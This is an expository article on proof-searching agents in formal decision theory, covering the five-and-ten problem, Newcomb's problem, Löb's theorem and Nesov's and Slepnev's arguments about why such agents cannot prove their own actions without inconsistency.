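# Whether proof-searching agents can know their own actions without inconsistency

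## An agent that decides by searching for proofs

In one family of formal models of decision-making, an agent is a computer program with access to its own source code and that of the world around it. The agent searches for mathematical proofs of what would follow from each of its possible actions, then takes the action with the best proven consequence. Researchers have worked on such models since about 2010, largely in posts on the forum LessWrong and in papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The models make an old puzzle precise. A deterministic agent will take only one action, and an agent with full knowledge of itself could in principle work out which one, so it is unclear what it means for the agent to compare that action with the others.

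A standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill (action 1) or a ten-dollar bill (action 2), and it cares only about money. As a program, the problem is very short:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 5
    if agent() == 2:
        return 10
```

The program `agent()` returns the number of an action, and the program `world()` calls `agent()` and returns the payoff. The agent can take a 5 bill (action 1) or a 10 bill, and it should take the 10. But suppose that, before comparing the two bills, it proves that it will take the 10. It has then proved that "`agent()` returns 1" is false. In ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, so the agent can prove that if it takes the 5, it gets a million, even though the sensible answer is 5. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes more generally how, once an agent can know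 its own behaviour, it becomes hard to reason about what would happen if it behaved differently.

### Programs without inputs

Neither `agent()` nor `world()` takes an input. A program without inputs, if it halts, has exactly one output, determined by its code alone. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) considers the objection that the calls to `agent()` inside `world()` are an input. He replies that one can replace each call with the code of `agent()`. The result is a single longer program in which nothing can vary.

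A is the number that `agent()` returns, and U (for "utility") is the number that `world()` returns. In the five-and-ten problem, either A=1 and U=5, or A=2 and U=10. The code already determines which, so there seems to be nothing to choose. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) raise the same worry about any deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment. They ask what actions it "could have" taken if it is going to select exactly one.

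Nesov answers that the code determines U, but the agent cannot necessarily work out what U is. The agent starts from some facts about the two programs and can derive only so many more before it has to act. It normally cannot derive "A=1" in advance, but it can make "A=1" true by returning 1. If it has already proved "A=1 implies U=5", returning 1 also makes "U=5" true. In this sense, an agent can control the output of a program that has no inputs.

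The agent therefore searches for statements of the form "A=a implies U=u", where a is a possible action and u is a particular payoff. A possible action is an expression that the agent can carry out directly, such as the numeral 1 or 2.

Newcomb's problem, a much-debated case from philosophical decision theory, is a better test of this method than the two bills. A predictor has prepared two boxes. One always holds 1,000. The other holds 1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take that box alone (action 1), and nothing if it expects the agent to take both (action 2). Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote the problem as a program much like this one:

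```
def world():
    small = 1000
    big = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return big + small
    return big
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction and the second is the choice. If A=2, the first call returns 2, so the big box is empty. The second call also returns 2, so the program adds the 1,000 from the small box, and U=1000. If A=1, the big box holds 1,000,000 and the program adds nothing, so U=1000000. Both conditionals, "A=1 implies U=1000000" and "A=2 implies U=1000", follow from the code of `world()` alone, so they hold for any agent.

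A simpler method would work in such an easy case. One reader of Slepnev's post proposed that the agent replace every call to `agent()` with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and keep whichever number pays more. Slepnev conceded that the proof search adds little for worlds of this kind. The two methods give different results in a variant of Nesov's, where the predictor is a separate program, `predictor()`, with entirely different code that always computes the same output as `agent()`. The program now calls `predictor()` to fill the big box, and the only visible call to `agent()` is the one at which the agent picks up its boxes. Replacing that call with 2 always adds 1,000, whatever the big box holds. An agent that works by replacement therefore takes both boxes, and since the predictor's output matches its own, it finds the big box empty and leaves with 1,000. An agent that searches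 for proofs can do better if it can prove that the two programs have the same output. From that lemma it recovers both of the earlier conditionals, and it leaves with 1,000,000. Nesov therefore argues that a decision problem should not specify in advance how the outcome depends on the action, because finding that dependence is most of the agent's work.

### Implication and moral arguments

In these statements, "implies" means material implication, which is narrower in meaning than the everyday "if". "P implies Q" is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case.

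| P | Q | P implies Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Mathematics needs the last two rows, even though they look odd. For every whole number n, if n is divisible by 4, then n is even. This claim also covers numbers that aren't divisible by 4, such as 6, which is even, and 3, which is odd. If the conditional were false for either number, the general claim would be false. So a conditional with a false "if" part is true whether or not its "then" part is true, and logicians call it vacuously true.

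Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem returns 1. Then "A=2" is false, so "A=2 implies U=1000", "A=2 implies U=0" and "A=2 implies U=5000000" are all vacuously true, and their truth doesn't show what returning 2 is worth. The agent's method depends instead on which conditionals it can prove. It can prove the first by reading the code of `world()`. If it could also prove either of the others, it could prove that A is not 2, because U cannot have two values at once.

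The problem with the two bills has the same source. An agent that has proved "A=2" has also proved that A is not 1, and in one more step it can prove "A=1 implies U=1000000". An agent that chooses the action with the highest proven payoff would then take the 5, contradicting its proof that A=2.

Nesov calls a statement a *moral argument*, in a sense unrelated to ethics, if proving it justifies the agent in taking the corresponding action. He describes such statements as "calls for action". He first applied the name to the two Newcomb conditionals joined by "and", which together make the case for action 1. He soon also used it for the single conditional "A=a implies U=u", which is more convenient. Nothing in the logic leads from a moral argument to an action. One reader of Nesov's post supposed that the agent must have an axiom that lets it deduce its choice from the conditionals. Nesov answered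 that it needs none, since the agent acts on moral arguments only because its program is written that way.

### Theories, proofs and what they leave out

A formal *theory* consists of a precisely specified language, a set of axioms and a set of inference rules. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier formulas in the list. A program can check such a list mechanically, so it can also go through all possible proofs in order of length. The agent searches for proofs in a theory S, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and the principle of induction. The language of PA mentions only numbers, but numbers can encode programs, their runs and proofs. PA can therefore express both "`agent()` returns 1" and "PA proves that `agent()` returns 1".

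S is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves about numbers and programs is true. A sound theory is always consistent, since contradictions are not true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. A contradiction implies everything, so an inconsistent theory proves every moral argument, with every payoff, and is useless to an agent.

If a program without inputs halts, S can prove what it returns, because the run has finitely many steps and S can verify each one by simple arithmetic. The run written out in full is such a proof. So if `agent()` returns 2, then S proves "A=2" and refutes "A=1". Fallenstein observes in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that for any agent of this kind, the theory proves the action the agent takes and disproves all the others. This does not mean that the agent finds these proofs in time. The proof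 that writes out the agent's run contains a record of its whole search, so it is longer than anything the search reached.

Two classical theorems limit what S can prove about itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory like S, with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic, cannot prove its own consistency. Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, but any proof of this has to come from outside PA.

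Löb's theorem is less familiar. Write "box P" for the statement, expressible inside S, that S proves P. Löb's theorem is then this: if S proves "box P implies P", then S proves P. In symbols,

□(□P → P) → □P.

TheVStatement "box P implies P" means that if S proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for statements P that it also proves. *Löb's theorem*, a page on the online mathematics wiki nLab, presents Gödel's theorem as a special case. If P is 0=1, then "box P implies P" amounts to the claim that S does not prove 0=1, which means that S is consistent. If S proved this claim, it would by Löb's theorem also prove 0=1.

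*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) contains a good example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each either cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and both are copies of FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate and otherwise defects. Two FairBots with enough time to search always cooperate, though one might expect both to defect because neither finds a proof about the other. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If S proves P, then each FairBot will find a proof that its opponent cooperates, and will itself cooperate, so P is true. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves "box P implies P". By Löb's theorem, S then proves P, so both programs find their proofs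 and cooperate. The argument assumes unlimited searches, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for programs with limited resources.

### Slepnev's agent

Slepnev's post of August 2010 combined these pieces into a complete agent. The idea comes from updateless decision theory, which Dai (2009) first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* for an algorithm that has its own source code and its observations as data and must choose an output. Dai left the logical reasoning to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module", which Slepnev's agent replaces with a search for proofs.

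The agent goes through all proofs in S up to some maximum length. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of the form "A=a implies U=u", the agent records the pair (a, u). After reaching the limit, it returns the a from the pair with the largest u. In the five-and-ten problem, it finds "A=1 implies U=5" and "A=2 implies U=10", and returns 2. In Newcomb's problem, it returns 1.

The limit ensures that the search always ends. One reader worried about infinite regress in a world where two copies of the agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent ran that world to see what happens, it would start a copy of itself, which would run the world again, and so on. Slepnev's agent avoids this because it only proves things about `world()` and never runs it. If the agent reaches the limit without finding a moral argument, Slepnev suggested that it take a random or fixed action. He also noted that the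 design suits only worlds whose payoff depends solely on what `agent()` returns. If `world()` inspects the agent's code or counts its computing steps, it can penalize any given design, so no agent does well in every world. Slepnev did not present the agent as practical, since going through all proofs takes far too long even for toy problems.

Most of the conditionals that the agent compares have false "if" parts, so it is not obvious that the method should work. But the winning conditional, "A=a implies U=u", has a true "if" part, because the agent returns a. If S is sound, U must therefore equal u. Consistency alone is enough, because both programs halt and S proves their actual outputs. If the real payoff differed from u, S would prove two different values for U. The agent therefore always receives the payoff on which it acted, but this guarantee covers only the action taken. As a commenter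 on Slepnev's post pointed out, the argument does not show that the agent would have received 5 if it had returned 1, and it is not clear what that claim would mean outside the algorithm.

The losing conditionals still matter, because a wrong payoff for an action could lead the agent to reject it. Slepnev and Nesov argue that this does not happen in simple worlds with a generous length limit. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent proved both "A=2 implies U=1000" and "A=2 implies U=2000". Together these show that A is not 2, so the agent could prove in a few more lines that A=2 implies a payoff of a billion. If it found no higher payoff for action 1, it would return 2, and S would prove both that A is 2 and that A is not 2. If it could prove absurdly high payoffs for action 1 as well, S would refute both actions, and the agent would still return one of them. Either way S would be inconsistent.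 So if S is consistent, the agent finds at most one payoff for each action, and in Newcomb's problem those payoffs are the two that come from the code of `world()`. The result depends on the details of the search, however. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related agent, with a default action, that takes the 5 because of a vacuously true conditional.

An onlooker who trusts S can use this reasoning to predict that Slepnev's agent will return 1 in Newcomb's problem. The agent has the same source code, but it cannot repeat the prediction without showing that no proof of a higher payoff for action 2 is still to come before the limit. That follows from the consistency of S, but by Gödel's theorem S does not prove its own consistency. The agent could instead try to check every proof up to the limit, one at a time, but the record of that check would be longer than any proof it has time to examine.

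## How the agent can refer to its own action and outcome

Every moral argument involves A, the number that `agent()` actually returns, and the agent must prove such statements before it returns anything. It therefore needs an expression for its own action that it can use without having the value. Nesov supplied one in October 2010, a month after *Controlling Constant Programs*. He added the symbols A and U to the language of S and gave each an axiom describing it in terms of the program that computes it.

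### Turning the program into a formula

The language of PA has no words for programs, so the construction starts with a formula of arithmetic, w(x), that is true of x exactly when `agent()` returns x. A program's state at each step consists of the contents of its memory and its place in the code, and a single number can encode that state. A number can also encode a list, for example by using the entries as exponents of successive primes. The list 3, 1, 4 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000, and factorizing 15,000 recovers the list. A complete run is a list of states, so one number can encode it too. The formula w(x) is then "there is a number s that encodes a complete run of `agent()` with output x", written using addition and multiplication.

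Suppose the agent returns 2. Its run has a code number, and S can prove by calculation that the run starts correctly, that each state leads to the next, and that the last one returns 2. So S proves w(2). S also proves that at most one number satisfies w, because each state of the program has only one successor. Nesov relies here on the general theorem that arithmetic can *represent* every function a program can compute. Even Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without induction, is enough. For a program without inputs, the theory proves w(n) if the program returns n, and refutes w(n) if it returns anything else.

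The axiom w(A) now introduces the symbol A. Since S proves w(A) and w(2), and proves that only one number satisfies w, it proves "A=2", and therefore that A is not 1. Without the proof of uniqueness, S could refute each of w(1), w(3), w(4) and so on, and still be unable to prove that A is 2.

One reader objected that a definition cannot extend a theory, because it yields no new theorems. Nesov answered that it does, but that every new theorem contains the new symbol and can be translated into the old language. "A=2" becomes w(2). If v(x) is the matching formula for `world()`, "A=1 implies U=5" becomes "w(1) implies v(5)". The new symbols therefore add nothing to what S can prove about programs, but they make it possible to state moral arguments without quoting the code.

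The formula w describes the code of `agent()`, and that code has to contain the axiom w(A), because the agent searches for proofs that use it. Gödel's diagonal lemma, which provides formulas that refer to themselves, makes this possible despite the apparent circularity. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own source code. The programmer writes the agent with a blank where the description of its code belongs, and adds instructions for filling the blank. Applied to the unfinished text, these instructions produce a description of the finished program, so the agent does not have to contain a full copy of itself.

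### True, provable, and proved in time

If the agent returns 2, then "A=2" is true and S proves it, but the agent does not necessarily prove it before acting. Nesov distinguishes between the statement being true, S proving it, and the agent proving it before acting.

If "A=2" is true, it is also provable, unlike the consistency of PA, which is true but not provable in PA. One reader doubted this in the comments on Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), arguing that a sound proof system can prove nothing interesting about a program that uses the same system.

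The doubt is justified for programs that may never stop. *Generating a Theorem that is True but Unprovable* (2011), a University of North Carolina handout, constructs a program that in effect searches without limit for a proof that it never halts, and halts if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and halt, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof, so the program runs forever, and "this program never halts" is true but unprovable. Slepnev's agent also searches for proofs about itself, but only up to a fixed length. Its run is therefore finite, so S can record it.

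The agent proves less than S does because it has to stop and act. Nesov mentions that the search could end after a maximum number of proof steps, after a time limit, or when the agent proves any one of a set of sufficient statements. If A is 2, the assumption "A=1" contradicts the axioms, but the agent can derive consequences from it for the whole search without deriving the contradiction.

The written-out run of the agent, or transcript, is longer than any proof the agent reaches. Suppose proofs are strings in an alphabet of ten symbols, and the agent checks every string of up to 100 symbols. It spends at least one step on each of these more than 10¹⁰⁰ strings, and the transcript needs at least one line per step. The transcript therefore has more than 10¹⁰⁰ lines, while the agent reads nothing longer than 100 symbols. Raising the limit widens the gap, since each extra symbol makes the transcript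 about ten times longer. The transcript is also too long under other stopping rules. Reading a proof takes at least one step per line, so a run in which the agent read its own transcript would have more steps than the transcript records.

This argument applies only to the transcript. A program can run for a very long time and still have a short proof of its output:

```
def slow():
    for i in range(10**100):
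        pass
    return 2
```

PA proves by induction that a loop counting up to n halts for every n. The whole proof, including this step, fits on a page.

Agents that search for proofs have more complicated code, but there are shortcuts for them too. When a FairBot plays against its copy, it finds a proof that the copy will cooperate. The copy runs the same code in the same situation, so the first FairBot has also proved what it will do itself, while its own search is still running. The proof comes from Löb's theorem and contains no transcript of either program. The discussion of *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* uses the theorem similarly to show that a certain agent will act on a misleading proof.

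The agent can also take a shortcut through a faster program with the same output. Dai observed in a comment on a later post of Nesov's that the length of a transcript is proportional to the running time of the program it describes. An agent with a long enough search can therefore find the transcripts of faster programs, but never its own. In the variant of Newcomb's problem with a separate `predictor()`, suppose that the predictor is fast and returns 1. If the agent finds the predictor's transcript and proves that the predictor's output is the same as its own, it can conclude in one more step that A=1.

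It is harder to say whether Slepnev's agent can find a short enough proof of its own action. To predict itself by the onlooker's reasoning, it would have to prove that S yields no contradiction from proofs up to a certain length. Checking those proofs one at a time takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length. But a reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* pointed to research on statements of the form "this theory has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less". For each n, the standard set theory ZF proves this about itself, and the length of the proof grows only polynomially with n. Such a proof could still be too long for the agent, but it is far shorter than the exhaustive check, so the length of that check is a poor guide to what the agent can prove.

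One of Nesov's readers had already argued in 2010 that the agent cannot prove its own action, except perhaps at the very end of its search, because a contradiction would follow. Nesov replied that he was not sure there was any general barrier, and that he might be missing something. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, the later post on which Dai commented, Nesov (2012) still thought that an agent would not normally predict its own decision, but found it unclear how to guarantee this. Since S proves the action in any case, a designer can at most hope that the agent doesn't find a proof before it decides.

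### Sense, denotation and possible actions

A person can know that a friend's phone number is the same as last year's without knowing the number, but they need the digits to dial it. The description "my friend's phone number" and the digits have the same *denotation*, because they pick out the same number, but they differ in *sense*, which is the way they pick it out. Nesov applies this distinction, which comes from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, to A. If the agent returns 2, then "A" and "2" have the same denotation, but the sense of "A" comes from the axiom w(A), which describes a program.

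The same holds for U, whose definition can determine whether the agent has anything to choose. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that takes the 10 makes `world()` return 10. The one-line program `return 10` has the same output, but if U is defined by that program, U is 10 whichever bill the agent takes. In the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, one reader suggested that a function would capture what the agent wants better than a program would, since many programs compute the same function. Nesov disagreed, arguing that a program without inputs defines a single constant, and that it matters to the agent how the program defines that constant, "and not at all what that constant is".

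To act, the agent needs its action expressed in a form it can carry out directly. Nesov defines the possible actions *syntactically*, as a set of expressions that the agent recognizes as strings of symbols and can execute. In one of his examples, the expressions "2+2" and "5" both make the agent pull the second lever, while "4" does nothing. The agent treats "2+2" and "4" differently, even though they are equal, because it compares the strings without working out what they denote.

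"A" is not one of these expressions. S proves "A=A implies U=U" immediately, for every agent and every world. The statement looks like a moral argument, but it contains no payoff to compare with others and no action to carry out. If "A" were a possible action, the agent would have to run itself to find out what `agent()` returns, then return that.

In a long exchange in the comments on this point, one reader took Nesov to mean that the agent cannot prove "A=X" for any possible action X. Nesov replied that he had claimed only that the formula "A" is not in the set of possible actions. The reader had also treated the link between expressions and deeds as an interpretation in the logician's sense, which assigns an object to every constant, including A. The agent's link is much narrower and assigns nothing to "A".

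The misreading is understandable, since Nesov's post makes both claims in the same sentence, but they need different support. A designer can rule out "A" as an action by leaving it out of the set of possible actions. Whether the agent can prove "A=2" depends on which short proofs exist and when the search reaches them, and the FairBots are examples of programs that do find such a proof.

### Outcomes that no program computes

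Nesov introduces U in the same way as A, with a formula for `world()`. Since the agent only proves things about `world()`, he allows any set of axioms that defines U, even if no program could compute its value. U could be a real number, an infinite set or another mathematical object, provided the agent has a list of possible outcomes and a way of ranking them. The definition of A can also take any form, as long as it is correct, but the agent itself must still be a program so that it can act.

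The drawback of this generality is that S may be unable to prove what a value is when axioms define it without a program. A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* proposed an example, in a comment he later withdrew, that uses Goodstein sequences. These are sequences of whole numbers that can grow enormously before they come down. Every one eventually reaches 0, but PA cannot prove that they all do. In the example, action 1 gives 10 if every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 and 5 otherwise, and action 2 gives 1.

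Suppose Slepnev's agent faces this problem and searches for proofs in PA. For action 2 it finds "A=2 implies U=1". For action 1 it can show that U is either 5 or 10, but this is not a moral argument, because it doesn't specify exactly one payoff. If the agent found "A=1 implies U=10" before its limit, it would return 1. PA would then prove "A=1", hence "U=10", and hence that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, which PA cannot prove. Similar reasoning rules out any other payoff above 1 for action 1. The agent therefore returns 2 and receives 1, although action 1 yields at least 5 whether or not every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. An agent that searched in set theory, which proves that they all do, could find the missing moral argument and take action 1.

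### The utility function

Once the agent has found its moral arguments, it no longer needs the original definition of U. In the five-and-ten problem, the axiom w(A), "A=1 implies U=5" and "A=2 implies U=10" together determine U without mentioning `world()`. Through its search, the agent has replaced a definition of the outcome that was separate from the action with one that depends on the action.

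Nesov expresses this dependence as a *utility function*, a function F that satisfies two conditions:

- The agent proves F(A)=U.
- For each possible action X, the agent proves F(X)=Z for some particular payoff Z.

Together these yield the moral argument "A=X implies U=F(X)" for every possible action X. In the five-and-ten problem, F(1)=5 and F(2)=10. The agent can therefore look for one function and find its maximum instead of proving a separate conditional for each action, which would be infeasible with very many actions.

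The requirement of a particular payoff excludes functions that are correct but useless. A function that returns U for every input trivially satisfies F(A)=U, but an agent that doesn't know the value of U cannot determine what that function returns for action 1. Nesov reworded his definition after publication to make clear that such functions don't count.

The requirement also excludes a more tempting candidate. Nesov considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the program receives the agent's action as an input:

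```
def world3(action):
    small = 1000
    big = 0 if predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    if action == 2:
        return big + small
    return big
```

`world3(A)` equals U because its input is the agent's actual action. But `world3(2)` is either 1,000 or 1,001,000, depending on what `predictor()` returns, which is the same number that `agent()` returns. Without the value of A, the agent cannot prove which payoff is correct, so `world3` is not a utility function in Nesov's sense. The function that is one gives 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and the agent has to discover it. Demski and Garrabrant later drew a related contrast between Alexei, who can poke the universe from outside and see what happens, and Emmy, who is part of the universe she is trying to influence, so it is not obvious what "choosing" means for her.

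Nesov argues that F is unique on the possible actions. Suppose F and G are both utility functions, with F(1)=5 and G(1)=7. Action 1 would then have two different payoffs, so the agent could prove that A is not 1. This normally does not happen for a possible action.

The word "normally" is essential because S does prove that A is not 1 if the agent returns 2. In the five-and-ten problem, S then proves F(A)=U for a function with F(2)=10 and F(1)=1000000, just as it does for the intended function. The equation fixes only the value for action 2. Whether the value for action 1 is unique depends on what the agent fails to prove before it acts.

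The axiom w(A) lets the agent reason about its action without having the value, but it doesn't stop the agent from deriving the value. Suppose the agent proves early on that A=1 in the `world3` problem. It can then prove that `predictor()` returns 1 and the big box is full, so `world3(1)` is 1,000,000 and `world3(2)` is 1,001,000. Now `world3` satisfies both of Nesov's conditions, and the agent has two utility functions, one that gives 1,000 for taking both boxes and another that gives 1,001,000.

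## Why knowing the action or the outcome leads to contradiction

An agent with two utility functions for the same problem has no sound basis for its choice. Nesov argued in October 2010 that a consistent agent normally stays out of this position, because it cannot prove which action it will take while it still has time to use the proof. His argument assumes that it can, and derives a contradiction. Call the payoff in a moral argument its *promise*, so that "A=1 implies U=500" has a promise of 500 for action 1. With Nesov's figures, the steps are these:

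1. The agent proves A=2 with time left in its search.
2. From A=2 it derives that A is not 1.
3. "A=1" is now a refuted "if" part, so the agent derives "A=1 implies U=100000", even if the payoff is in fact 1,000.
4. This promise is higher than all the others, so the agent returns 1.
5. S proves what any halting program returns, so S proves A=1. It also proves A=2, so S is inconsistent.

These steps are a proof by contradiction, not a story about an agent that foresees its action, changes its mind and breaks down. No consistent agent goes through them. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational likewise assumes that some fraction equals it, then shows that no such fraction exists. The steps here show that if S is consistent, an agent of this kind never proves A=2 with time left.

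In a 2012 discussion, one reader objected that an agent that proved its own action would go on to prove "stupid counterfactuals", change its decision and so make its theory inconsistent. Nesov replied that nothing changes, because the program returns only one action and S is either consistent or not. If S is consistent, the reader had shown that this chain of reasoning cannot occur. If an agent proves that it will take one box in Newcomb's problem, and then does so, it must have acted on something that favours one box, such as a counterfactual in which taking both yields minus 300. It cannot have acted on one in which taking both yields ten billion.

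The conclusion depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail. S must be consistent, and the agent must have time left, draw the useless inference in step 3, act on the highest promise, and have a high enough promise available.

### An inconsistent theory

If S is inconsistent, step 5 no longer contradicts anything, and an agent can prove A=2 early and then return 1. The agent is still a program, so it returns something. Nesov noted in the same discussion that an agent's knowledge can be inconsistent, and therefore useless, but there is still a fact about what the agent does.

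A designer could cause this by accident. Suppose she builds Slepnev's agent for the five-and-ten problem, expects it to take the 10, and adds "A=2" to its axioms as a hint. The agent now proves A=2 in one line, and by steps 2 and 3 it finds promises for action 1 as large as its length limit allows. If it returns 1, S proves both A=1 and A=2. If it returns 2, it must have found an equally large promise for action 2, but the real payoff is 10, so S proves two different values for U. S is inconsistent in both cases, and the hint "A=1" would have the same effect.

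The agent may never find the contradiction, because the proof that it returns 1 can be far longer than anything it reads. It would then take the 5 without any visible fault.

### Running out of time

Will Sawin made much the same argument a month before Nesov, in a comment on Nesov's earlier post. If an agent proves that it takes one action, it has also proved that it does not take another. It can then prove that the other action has a very high payoff, and an agent that proves this about an action does not take any other. Sawin concluded that an agent does not take an action it has proved it will take, if it has enough time left to extend the proof a little. He allowed one exception, for a proof "at the maximum proof length".

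The size of the exception depends on how the search ends. Suppose the agent reads every proof of up to 1,000 symbols, and steps 2 and 3 add 40 symbols to a proof of A=2. If the proof of A=2 has 900 symbols, the extended proof has 940, and the agent finds it. If the proof of A=2 has 980, the extended proof has 1,020, and the agent stops before reaching it. Only a proof of A=2 longer than 960 symbols avoids the contradiction, and only if no other proof within the limit reaches the same conclusion as the extended one. The agent can then return 2 consistently, but its search ends before it can use the fact that A=2.

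The exception is much larger if the agent goes through strings in order of length and stops after a fixed time. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10⁴⁰ times as many strings of 940 symbols as of 900. An agent that finds its proof of A=2 at 900 symbols will almost certainly run out of time before it reaches 940. If it instead kept a list of its theorems and built on them, it would need only a few more steps. So whether the agent has enough "time left" depends on how it searches. Nesov did not make the condition precise, and he listed it first among his open problems.

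Nesov had told Sawin that he knew of no general barrier to an agent proving its own action. After Sawin spelled out his argument, Nesov agreed that an agent that can still change its mind cannot prove that it won't. He had been thinking instead of an agent that keeps reasoning after it has settled on an action, when further moral arguments no longer make a difference.

### The useless inference

A person who has decided to take the ten-dollar bill would probably not go on to infer that the five-dollar bill is worth a fortune. Slepnev's agent would, because it goes through all proofs up to its limit, useful or not, and the proof of this conclusion is short.

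An agent with a more selective search might never derive "A=1 implies U=100000". It could then know that A=2 for the rest of its search and still return 2, and Nesov's argument would not apply to it. But the designer would have to make sure that the search avoids every such inference, and there are many of them. Once the agent has proved that A is not 1, it can prove "A=1 implies U=11" as easily as "A=1 implies U=100000", and in the five-and-ten problem a utility of 11 is enough to make A=1 look better than taking the 10.

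The alternative is to change the logic. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* mentioned relevant and paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The comment was about a different proposal, in which the agent could add its own assumptions and might add a false one, but the difficulty was the same.

### From the highest promise to an action

Step 4 drew the most questions when Nesov published the argument. One reader took it to be an inference inside S, from "A=1 implies U=100000" and the lower values of U for other actions to the theorem "A=1". The reader saw no reason to include such a rule in S and thought Nesov had given a good reason to leave it out. Without the rule, the agent performs action 1 and never infers that A=1.

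Nesov agreed that the agent never proves A=1, but the contradiction doesn't require it to. The agent has proved A=2 and returned 1, so one of its theorems is false. And by step 5, "A=1" is a theorem of S even if the agent never derives it.

The reader then raised a better objection. In Nesov's steps, the agent proves that it will take an action that it does not take, which a sound theory rules out. If the agent instead proves the action it really takes, it follows only that it did not act on a high promise for another action. Nesov answered that nothing in the set-up stops the agent from acting on such a promise. When A is 2, a consistent agent can prove only the actual payoff for action 2, but it can clearly prove a higher promise for action 1, and an agent with time left keeps looking for such promises. The reader's description is correct for an agent that stops looking or ignores what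 it finds, but Slepnev's agent does neither before it reaches its limit.

If S does contain the rule, the result is worse. Another reader proposed this in the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, adding the axiom that if two actions have different promises, A is not the action with the lower one. In the reader's example, action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 1,000,000, and S proves A=2 in a few lines. The reader saw no inconsistency, since S contains only the harmless conditional "A=1 implies U=1000" and never the statement "A=1".

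But the proof can continue. From A=2 it follows that A is not 1, and so that A=1 implies a payoff of a billion. Action 2 now has the lower implied payoff, a million against a billion, so by the axiom A is not 2. This contradicts A=2, so the axioms are inconsistent however long the agent searches. The reader wondered why an agent should not know that it maximizes utility. The reply was that the agent may know this, but cannot use it to work out how the outcome depends on its action. This is not much of a handicap, because the action itself depends on what the agent works out.

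Some programs avoid the problem because they do not compare the payoffs they can prove for each action. A FairBot that plays a copy of itself proves that it will cooperate, and it can then prove, for any payoff, that defecting would bring that payoff. It does not use such statements, so they do not affect its choice. Slepnev similarly described his earlier program for the Prisoner's Dilemma as cooperating if it could prove that both players would return the same action, "without comparing utilities".

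### A high enough promise

The last assumption fails only if the designer limits the payoffs that count. Nesov allows the agent to have an explicit list of possible outcomes. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem the list contains only 5 and 10, and the agent chooses action 2 in a tie. If it proves A=2, it can also prove "A=1 implies U=10", but no payoff above 10 counts. The two actions are then tied at 10, and the agent returns 2, as it had proved it would. If it chose action 1 in a tie, it would return 1 and the contradiction would reappear.

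This agent can also find the proof of its own action. For Slepnev's original design, such a proof would have to assume that S is consistent, to rule out a later proof of a higher payoff. With the list, it doesn't matter what else S proves, because the agent finds "A=2 implies U=10" early, no payoff it finds later can be higher, and ties go to action 2. S can prove this without assuming its own consistency, and the proof doesn't have to contain the whole search. If the length limit is large enough, the agent will find that proof before it stops.

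The method depends on what the designer puts on the list. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the list includes 1,001,000, the contents of both boxes when the big one is full. An agent that proved A=1 could then prove "A=2 implies U=1001000", a higher utility than the 1,000,000 for taking one box. It would therefore take both boxes, and Nesov's argument would apply again.

### Knowing the outcome

Nesov gives a parallel argument for U, with one extra step. Suppose the agent proves U=1000 with time left. This alone doesn't refute any action, but suppose the agent also proves "A=1 implies U=500". Together, these show that A=1 implies U is both 1000 and 500. That is a contradiction, so A=1 implies anything, including U=100000. Once the agent proves "A=1 implies U=100000", it returns 1. S therefore proves A=1, and with it U=500 as well as U=1000. So a consistent agent cannot have proved both statements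 with time left.

The second statement need not be spurious. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent proves "A=1 implies U=5" from the code of `world()`. If it also proved U=10, it could conclude that A is not 1 and must therefore be 2, so it could deduce its action from the outcome.

With more actions, the agent can run into the same problem after learning less. Suppose action 3 is to take a second ten-dollar bill instead of the first. Now U=10 leaves open whether A is 2 or 3, but it still rules out action 1, so the agent can prove that A=1 implies U=100,000. Knowing only that U is greater than 5 causes the same problem, because that also rules out action 1. Knowing that U is 5 or 10 is safe, because it rules out nothing.

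The agent therefore cannot prove even that it won't take an action it will obviously reject. Suppose action 4 is to burn all the bills, which pays 0. The agent easily proves "A=4 implies U=0", and an onlooker who trusts S can be certain that the agent won't return 4. But if the agent proved "A is not 4" with time left, it could also prove "A=4 implies U=100,000". The agent rejects action 4 by comparing payoffs, without proving that it will reject it.

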